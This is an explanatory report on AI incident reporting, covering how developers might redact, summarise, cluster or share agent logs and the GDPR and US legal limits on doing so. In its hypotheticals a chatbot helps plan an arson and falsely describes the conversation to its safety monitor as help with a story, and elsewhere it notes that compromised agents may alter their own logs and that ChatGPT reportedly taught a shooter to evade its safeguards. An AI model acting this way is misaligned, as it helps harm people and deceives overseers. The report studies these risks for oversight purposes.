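On January 15, Wang said that OpenAI had redacted the conversations to a "frankly mindboggling" degree, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). She told the company to redo the work quickly and redact less. A developer that redacts its own incident log has a similar conflict of interest, and an investigator can't tell whether a redaction hides a patient's name or an instruction that would embarrass the company.

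Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over far more material. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she added 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output from before the company installed a filter to stop the chatbot from reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

In July, the news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The sanctions could bar the company from using the 20 million conversations in its defense. On November 2, the parties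 were still waiting for a ruling on the copyright claims themselves, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The case is a poor test of whether removing names protects users, because the court restricts what the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts may do with the sample, and they are looking for copied articles and have no reason to identify users. The operators of a public incident database can't impose such limits on its readers.

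### One conversation in three versions

Suppose Ruth manages a physiotherapy practice in a small coastal town. On a Tuesday evening, she tells her office's AI agent that Daniel, the only physiotherapist, has to be in court on Thursday over custody of his daughter. She asks it to "cancel Thursday's patients and explain". The agent opens the appointment book, finds 11 patients and sends them all one email that discloses the custody hearing and shows every recipient's address. A patient complains, and the company that built the agent decides to file a report.

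The full log contains Ruth's message, the agent's reasoning text, the appointment book and the command that sent the email. An investigator can see that the agent took "explain" to mean that the patients should hear the real reason. She can also see that the agent made a second mistake by not using the email program's option to send separate messages. If the developer gives her access to the model, she can run the same task 100 times and count how often it goes wrong. But she and everyone else who handles the report can also read about Daniel's family and the patients' injuries.

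For the redacted version, an editor replaces the names, addresses, phone numbers and town with labels. Each person needs their own consistent label, because if Ruth, Daniel and the patients all become "[name]", the investigator can't tell whether the agent revealed the user's own secret or somebody else's. Labels like "[person 1]" and "[person 2]" let her tell, but any of the 11 patients would still recognize the story. A neighbor who knows that the town's only physiotherapist was in court that Thursday might recognize it too.

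The editor could go further and change the custody hearing to "a private matter". The investigator would then have to take the editor's word that the matter was private enough for the agent to have made a mistake. She also couldn't rerun the task reliably, because a model may behave differently when given "[private matter]" than when given text about a custody hearing. The editor could instead invent a substitute, such as a hearing about an unpaid debt, which would keep the text natural. But only someone with the original could check whether the invented version led to the same mistake for the same reason.

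The categorical version might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Office agent |
| Tools used | Calendar, email |
| Type of harm | Disclosure of personal information |
| People affected | 10 to 49 |
| Human approval before the action | None |
| Main cause | Agent misread the instruction |

Hardly anyone could identify Ruth or Daniel from this table, but an investigator also couldn't challenge the last entry. Another engineer with the same log might have chosen "user gave an unclear instruction", which puts the blame on Ruth. The table also leaves out the visible email addresses, because the form has room for only one main cause. If ten developers each had an agent that put all recipients in one field, the table might never show it.

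### Letting investigators see less

Redaction and fixed categories are two of at least five ways to share less than the full log. Each one takes away something that an investigator might want to check:

| Method | What the investigator gets | What she can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | The developer's account of events | Whether the writer skipped a step or played down a cause |
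| Fixed categories | A completed form | Whether the entries fit, and in what order things happened |
| Redacted excerpts | Parts of the log without identifying details | What the redactions cover, and what came before and after the excerpt |
| Inspection at the developer's premises | The full log, but no copy | Questions that occur to her later, and logs the developer didn't show her |
| Automated clustering | Descriptions of groups of similar conversations | Any single conversation, especially an unusual one |

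A written summary is probably the easiest version for engineers at another company to use, because it can give the order of events without quoting anyone. But whoever writes it has to interpret the log. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses web pages. Its log may record only a click on a certain part of the screen, while the reader needs to know that this was the "approve" button. If the writer gets this wrong, readers who have only the summary can't correct it.

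A developer might have an AI agent write the summary, especially if the log is very long. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit weaknesses in the agent to make it disclose information the developer didn't mean to release. The agent could even hide the information in harmless-looking text, and a longer report has more room to hide it. Someone should compare the summary with the log before it leaves the company.

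Excerpts depend on who picks them. OpenAI wanted to use a search to choose the ChatGPT conversations, and the news organizations objected because their experts also wanted to study conversations the search would miss. In Ruth's case, a search for "custody" would find her message and the email but might miss the email program's option to send separate messages.

Ezell and colleagues recommend putting only redacted or non-sensitive parts of the log in the report and keeping the full log for investigators who ask for it. For severe incidents, they also want developers to let investigators examine the model itself, on the developers' premises if necessary. They compare this access with the tests the British and American government AI safety institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

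An inspector who visits the company could read Ruth's whole conversation, run the task again with the real names and take away only her own notes. That protects Ruth and Daniel better than sending the log to several offices. The inspector would also have less to hand over if someone subpoenaed her.

The inspector still depends on the developer to find the right log. OpenAI's review of its agents' activity in 2026 covered far more data than any inspector could read. She would have to use the company's search tools and trust its description of what they can do, which is one of the issues the newspapers and OpenAI are now disputing in court.

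A cryptographic hash could at least show whether anyone had changed the log between the developer's report and the inspector's visit. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the code. The developer would send the hash to the custodian with its report, and the inspector would compute it again when she arrived. But this can't reveal changes made before the report, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs to hide what it did.

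Other people also have to trust the inspector. Ezell and colleagues note that regulators may lack the expertise to analyze an AI incident in depth and that there is no reliable way yet to turn a private investigation into public accountability. They suggest releasing part of the data or reporting regularly on trends.

### Clustering conversations automatically

Anthropic introduced a system called Clio in December 2024 to study how people used its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, and a model labels each group. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size.

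Clio can reveal patterns that don't show up in any one conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. If agents at 300 clinics had made the same mistake as Ruth's, a system like Clio might group them under a label such as "agent reveals private reason for cancellation". A regulator would then know that the problem was widespread without learning any patient's name.

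If the mistake had happened only three times, the minimum group size would probably hide it. This is a serious weakness for incident reporting, because the most important incidents may be the rarest. Clustering is better for measuring how common a known failure is than for explaining a new one. An investigator also can't verify a cluster's label without access to some of the conversations behind it.

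The minimum should count people, not just conversations. Otherwise, someone who talks to a chatbot 500 times about the same lawsuit could form a group of her own. Even if the minimum counts accounts, an attacker could meet it by creating fake ones, much as an attacker can plant reports to meet a minimum count.

Other developers have since worked on similar methods. In 2025, Google researchers proposed Urania, which adds differential privacy to this kind of clustering but produces less detailed descriptions. That same year, OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT use in which automated classifiers sorted the messages without the researchers reading them. Both projects were designed to study ordinary use by very large numbers of people, not to explain a single accident.

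A custodian could give different versions of a report to different readers. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest varying the level of detail depending on whether the report is for the public, people who need to reproduce the incident, or a court. In Ruth's case, the public could get the completed form, other developers a written summary, and an inspector the full log at the company's premises. The custodian should give each version a different reference number, or someone who obtained two versions could match them and learn more about Ruth and Daniel than either was supposed to reveal.

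## Data-protection duties when a report contains personal data

Privacy law also limits what a developer may put in an incident report. The limits depend on where the user lives, who receives the report and whether the developer had to send it.

### One conversation and three reports

Suppose Luc, a bus driver in a French town, tells a chatbot that he has epilepsy, that his employer has stopped him from driving because of it, and that he wants to burn down the depot. The chatbot helps him plan the fire. In its notes for the developer's safety monitor, it describes the conversation as help with a short story, so nobody at the company reads the conversation. Two weeks later, Luc sets the fire, which badly burns a night watchman, and police arrest Luc.

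The developer, an American company, reports the incident to three bodies:

- The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, because the incident seriously injured someone.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, because the company's lawyers think the false notes meet SB 53's deception test.
- An industry exchange, voluntarily, so that other developers can check whether their models mislead their monitors too.

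The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects Luc even though the developer is American, because it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

### Whether the reports contain personal data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Under Recital 26, which explains this definition, organizations should consider every means that they or someone else would be reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time needed and the available technology.

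Luc's messages clearly relate to him. The EU Court of Justice wrote in a press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that a person's opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to that person. Luc's complaints about his manager are also information about the manager, and the report contains information about the watchman.

Deleting Luc's name wouldn't be enough if the report still mentioned a bus driver and a depot fire, because anyone could search the local news. In a 2024 case about a press release that named nobody, the court considered whether readers could identify the person with information from the internet. Such searches are becoming easy, as Li's test with the scientists' interviews showed.

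The developer could replace Luc's name with "user 4471" and keep the key in a separate, secured file. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymization. The report remains personal data for the developer, who still has the key. It is harder to say whether it is also personal data for the three recipients.

### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

The leading case on that question arose from the failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. In 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote off or converted the bank's shares and some of its debt. The Board later invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation.

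According to the CJEU's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Board gave each comment it received a random 33-digit code and kept the commenters' identities in a separate database. In 2019, it sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, an auditing firm, which had no access to that database. Some commenters complained that the Board's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, agreed and reprimanded the Board.

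In September 2025, the Court of Justice rejected the European Data Protection Supervisor's argument that pseudonymized data are personal data for everybody who holds them. The coded comments Deloitte received might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the people who wrote them by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information.

But the Board still had to tell people about Deloitte. The court held that this duty arose when the Board collected the comments, at which point the Board could identify who had written them. Whether Deloitte could later identify them did not affect that duty. The court sent the rest of the case back to a lower court without deciding whether Deloitte could have identified anyone.

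The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation requires courts to interpret matching provisions the same way as the GDPR's. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted the court's approach in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another.

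### What the ruling means for the developer and the custodians

The developer still has data-protection duties if it replaces Luc's name with a code before it sends the reports. When it collected his messages, it had to tell him what kinds of organizations might receive them, even if none of those organizations could identify him.

The AI Office probably has to treat the coded report as personal data too. The court cited an earlier case in which data counted as personal because the holder had legal means of getting the missing information from someone else. The AI Office can require developers of general-purpose models to provide information, so it may be able to ask who user 4471 is.

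The industry exchange has no such power, and its members could promise in a contract not to look for Luc. The court has said that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate effort. It is unclear whether a private contract would carry as much weight as a legal prohibition. If the report described the depot fire, a contract also wouldn't make Luc any harder to find.

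The exchange must also consider what its recipients know. If it sends the report to 100 members and some of them could reasonably identify Luc, the report is personal data for that transfer, even if the exchange's staff couldn't identify him. A version that mentions only a user's plan for a violent crime and the false description in the model's notes would more likely be anonymous.

### A proposed change to the definition

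In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to Mondaq's *EU Omnibus*, information would not be personal for an organization that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymized data stop being personal for certain organizations.

In a joint opinion on February 10, 2026, summarized by the Belgian legal news site Lexgo, Europe's privacy regulators argued that the definition of personal data should state what such data are, not what they aren't. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymized data no longer fall under the GDPR, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

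The EU's member states dropped the new definition from the negotiating position they agreed on October 21. They would instead add an Article 25a explaining when pseudonymized data are personal, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The article would still distinguish between an organization and an independent recipient that can't identify anyone, but it would treat a contractor that processes data on the organization's behalf like the organization itself. An exchange that only stored reports for the developer could therefore be treated like the developer, unlike one that decided for itself how to use them.

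Critics think this text would change more than its supporters think it would. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the privacy group noyb's objection that user IDs and similar pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR.

None of this is law yet. As of November 24, the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before negotiations could begin, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The existing definition, as the court has interpreted it, still applies to Luc's case.

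### A legal basis for each report

An organization needs one of six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to use personal data. The two that matter most here are complying with a legal obligation and pursuing a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh.

| Report | Likely legal basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To the AI Office | Legal obligation | It covers only what the developer needs to send to comply |
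| To California | Legitimate interest | A Californian duty isn't a legal obligation for this purpose |
| To the exchange | Legitimate interest | The members may not need any personal data |

The entry for California follows from Article 6, which recognizes only obligations under EU law or a member state's law. SB 53 makes the report mandatory, but a developer could still have to justify including Luc's data as if it had volunteered the report.

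To rely on a legitimate interest, the developer has to show that its purpose is legitimate, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that Luc's interests don't outweigh its own. Helping other companies fix their monitors is a reasonable purpose. But the exchange can explain the false notes without mentioning Luc's job or illness, so the developer probably couldn't show that it needs to include those details. Luc could also hardly have expected the developer's competitors to read about his epilepsy.

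The report to the AI Office would have a different legal basis if police had arrested Luc before he set the fire. With nobody hurt and no other serious harm, the event would be a near miss, so the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents normally wouldn't apply. The developer could still report it, but would have to rely on its legitimate interest.

The member states' negotiating position might make voluntary reports easier to justify. According to The Paypers, a new provision would presume that companies using or training AI have a legitimate interest in processing personal data. Max Schrems, a privacy activist quoted in the same article, calls this "digital expropriation". It is uncertain whether the presumption would cover sending a user's data to competitors after an incident.

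### The illness and the crime

Mentioning Luc's epilepsy needs extra justification. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies, and a legitimate interest isn't one of them. The Court of Justice has held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal health information only indirectly. Changing "epilepsy" to "a condition that stopped him from driving" would therefore not avoid Article 9 if readers could still identify Luc.

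Luc could give explicit consent, but he has little reason to. Another exception covers legal claims, so the developer could use the conversation to defend itself if the watchman sued. That exception wouldn't justify sending the conversation to an exchange for general learning.

The most plausible exception for the AI Office is substantial public interest, based on EU or national law. That law must be proportionate and contain specific safeguards. The AI Act expressly allows developers to use sensitive data to detect bias in some circumstances, but its provisions on incident reports don't mention sensitive data. A cautious developer would therefore leave any mention of epilepsy out of the report.

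The watchman's burns are harder to leave out, because they are the reason the report is mandatory. They are also health data about someone whose name may be in the newspaper. A very strict reading of Article 9 of the GDPR would make it difficult to report an injury that the AI Act requires developers to report. Regulators will probably accept a short description of the injury, but clearer wording in the law would help.

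Under Article 10, organizations may use data about criminal convictions and offenses only under the control of an official authority or if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice has held that this includes information about a criminal investigation even if no conviction follows, so the article very likely covers Luc's arrest. It is less clear whether the article covers a plan that he only describes to a chatbot, because whether planning is itself a crime depends on the offense and on who else is involved.

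The private exchange again has the weakest case. It isn't an official authority, and French law allows private companies to process offense data mainly for their own litigation. The developer could tell the exchange that the chatbot helped plan a violent crime, but should remove anything that links the description to Luc.

### What the AI Office asks for

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for AI models and for AI systems with high-risk uses. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the law calls models with systemic risk. Their developers must document serious incidents and report "relevant information" about them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, even if the AI system caused them only indirectly.

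Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Luc's general chatbot normally wouldn't be high-risk. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 73 started to apply on August 2, 2026, but the underlying requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. If one company makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, it reports to the AI Office instead of a national regulator.

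In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template. The guidance explains how AI can indirectly cause harm, for example when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis. It doesn't directly govern a report about Luc's chatbot.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55 of the AI Act. Under its ninth commitment, they should report an incident's dates, the harm, the victim or affected group, the model involved and the chain of events. They should also analyze the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. For serious harm to a person's health, the first report is due within 15 days.

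"Inputs" could mean Luc's own messages, including those that mention his epilepsy. But the code allows developers to redact whatever they must to comply with other EU law. The developer could summarize what Luc asked for and how the model misdescribed it, and keep the conversation for any later inspection.

Article 78 requires the AI Office and other authorities to keep what they receive confidential. It lists trade secrets, inspections, national security and legal proceedings, but not personal data, which EU privacy law protects separately. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for their work and must delete them when they no longer need them. They may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that keeps it confidential.

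A developer can be fined for sharing too much personal data or reporting too little. The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's main rules is 4% of worldwide yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. For breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, it is 3% or €15 million. A company with yearly revenue of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €400 million for oversharing and €300 million for failing to report.

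### Deleting data and telling people

The GDPR's data minimization principle requires developers to use no more personal data than they need. If the model became more helpful after the user described a medical grievance, the AI Office may need to know about the grievance, but the exchange could test for the same weakness with an invented user.

The developer may keep data that identify people only for as long as it needs them for its purpose. This can conflict with the code of practice, which asks developers to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, and that this may be too short to catch a slow attack. They also acknowledge that extensive logging conflicts with data minimization.

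In Luc's case, the company could keep its root-cause analysis for five years but delete or redact the conversation earlier. If the watchman sued, the company could keep the original conversation longer as evidence. It should record who may open the file and when it will next review whether to delete it.

The developer must also inform Luc. It should have told him in its privacy notice, before he typed anything, that government safety agencies and industry exchanges might receive data about incidents. A reference to "partners" probably wouldn't be clear enough for an exchange that includes competitors.

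The watchman never saw that notice. A company that gets data about a person from somebody else normally has to tell that person within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort or EU or national law expressly requires the company to obtain or disclose the data. Finding several hundred people in a hacked database may take that much effort, but one watchman is easy to find.

If an AI incident also exposes personal data, the developer may have to tell a privacy regulator within 72 hours. According to Lewis Silkin, EU member states want to extend that deadline to 96 hours and require a report only if the breach is likely to pose a high risk to people. They also want each country to have one entry point for reports under different EU laws, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

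### Sending Luc's data to California

Sending personal data outside the EU's legal area requires another safeguard. A company subject to the GDPR needs one even if it is in the United States. American companies can join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets them receive data from Europe if they follow certain privacy rules. A state agency such as the Office of Emergency Services can't join.

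The developer could ask the Office to sign the EU's standard contract for data transfers, but a state agency may be reluctant to accept its terms. The GDPR has exceptions for important public interests and certain one-off transfers, but they are poorly suited to routine reporting. The public interest must be one that EU or national law recognizes, and a company that uses the one-off exception must inform a privacy regulator and the person concerned.

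SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send any information about Luc. In the required short statement, the developer could write that a model had misdescribed a dangerous conversation to its monitor.

The exchange can join the Framework if it is eligible, or sign the standard contract. If it passes the report to members elsewhere, the same conditions may apply again. Anonymizing the report would avoid most of this work.

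### American limits on sharing conversations

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 may apply to Luc's conversation. Unless an exception applies, a company that provides communication, storage or computing services to the public may not voluntarily give the contents of a user's communications to anyone, or give account records to an American government body. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that the law also protects foreigners.

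Removing Luc's name might not help as much under this law as under the GDPR, because this law defines "contents" as any information about the substance or meaning of a communication. A summary of his plan could still count, even without his name. The developer would be safer describing what its model did wrong and leaving out what Luc wrote.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers chatbots, because Congress wrote it for services such as email and remote data processing. One argument for covering them is that they receive, store and process users' text much as other online services do. If Luc had asked the chatbot to correct a letter, he would have been using it for a kind of computer processing.

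The counterargument is that Luc was communicating with the developer's own product, not sending a message through it to somebody else. The law allows the intended recipient of a message to share it, and the developer could claim to be the recipient. The law's protection for remote computing also applies only if the company lacks permission to read the contents for other purposes. A developer that trains its models on conversations may not meet that condition. In 2024, a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta's social media services, but the state's supreme court agreed to review the ruling.

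If the act covers chatbots, it still allows disclosure with the user's consent. It also lets a company give information to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception doesn't require the company to disclose anything, and it wouldn't justify sending Luc's conversation to California weeks after the fire.

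The emergency exception may not cover foreign police either. The act defines a government body as an American federal, state or local one, so the exception doesn't clearly allow a company to send the contents of a conversation directly to French officers. The company could contact an American agency that can warn them, or argue that the user consented through its terms of service.

SB 53's incident-reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack, has no specific rule on personal information. It limits access to reports about a company's internal use of its models to officials who need them, but Luc was a member of the public. California's Information Practices Act requires state agencies to keep only the personal information they need and restricts its disclosure. Federal limits on disclosing conversations still apply when a state requires a report.

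### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The strongest pressure on developers to disclose conversations has come from a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but hadn't told the police.

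An automated system flagged conversations in which the Tumbler Ridge shooter described gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI decided the conversations didn't meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It also said that unexpected police visits could distress users and raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

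After OpenAI banned her, the Tumbler Ridge shooter used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI found it only after police had announced her name, and then gave the police information about it, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

OpenAI then changed its policy. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* describes a letter in which OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it would refer the same account to the police under its new rules. Mental health and behavioral experts now help review difficult cases, and the rules take into account that a dangerous user may not mention a target, a method or a date. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The minister said he hadn't yet seen a detailed plan.

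A lower threshold might have led police to Van Rootselaar, but nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack. A lower threshold would also send them to many people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 alarming accounts, ten of which belong to future attackers. If the reviewers refer 1,000 to the police, including eight of those ten, the police would investigate 992 people who weren't going to attack anyone.

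In September, an American journalist made public some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). British Columbia's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

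Even the province's privacy regulator wants OpenAI to disclose more. In February it asked for information about OpenAI's policies and how the company's applications interacted with the shooter, and OpenAI didn't comply. The regulator opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The regulator is examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, including whether those answers could influence behavior.

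A warning to the police needs a name and perhaps an address, but an incident report can leave out both. Another developer could still learn from Tumbler Ridge and check whether its own reviewers dismiss threats that lack a date, and whether a banned user can open another account.

The GDPR wouldn't necessarily have stopped the developer from warning French police about Luc. Recital 50 treats reporting a possible crime to the competent authority as a legitimate interest, unless a duty of secrecy prohibits it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is debatable whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Neither rule would justify sending Luc's name to an industry exchange.

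### Duties of the developer and the custodian

The developer has most of the duties because it collected Luc's data and chooses what to send. A custodian also has duties once it receives personal data, and these depend on what kind of body it is.

| Task | Developer | Custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to share | Find a legal basis for each report and remove unnecessary details | Ask only for what it needs |
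| Sensitive data | Remove health and crime details unless an exception applies | Check its own legal authority before using them |
| Informing people | Name the likely types of recipient when collecting data | Inform people itself if the law requires it |
| Transfers abroad | Put a safeguard in place before sending | Check again before passing data on |
| Storage | Set a deletion date for the log and the report | Delete personal data it no longer needs |
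| Security and identification | Protect the key that links a code to a user | Restrict access and prevent readers from identifying people |

The AI Office must follow the EU's privacy rules for its own institutions as well as Article 78 of the AI Act. California's agency follows state law, and the GDPR generally doesn't apply to it directly. A private exchange in the United States may also be outside the GDPR, but the contract under which it receives European data can impose similar duties. If the exchange has European staff or offices, the GDPR may apply directly.

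The custodian should have a procedure for reports that contain too much personal data. If the developer accidentally sends the exchange Luc's full conversation, the exchange should restrict access to it, tell the developer and delete it before any member receives a copy. The developer would still have to determine whether the mistake was a data breach that it must report to a privacy regulator.
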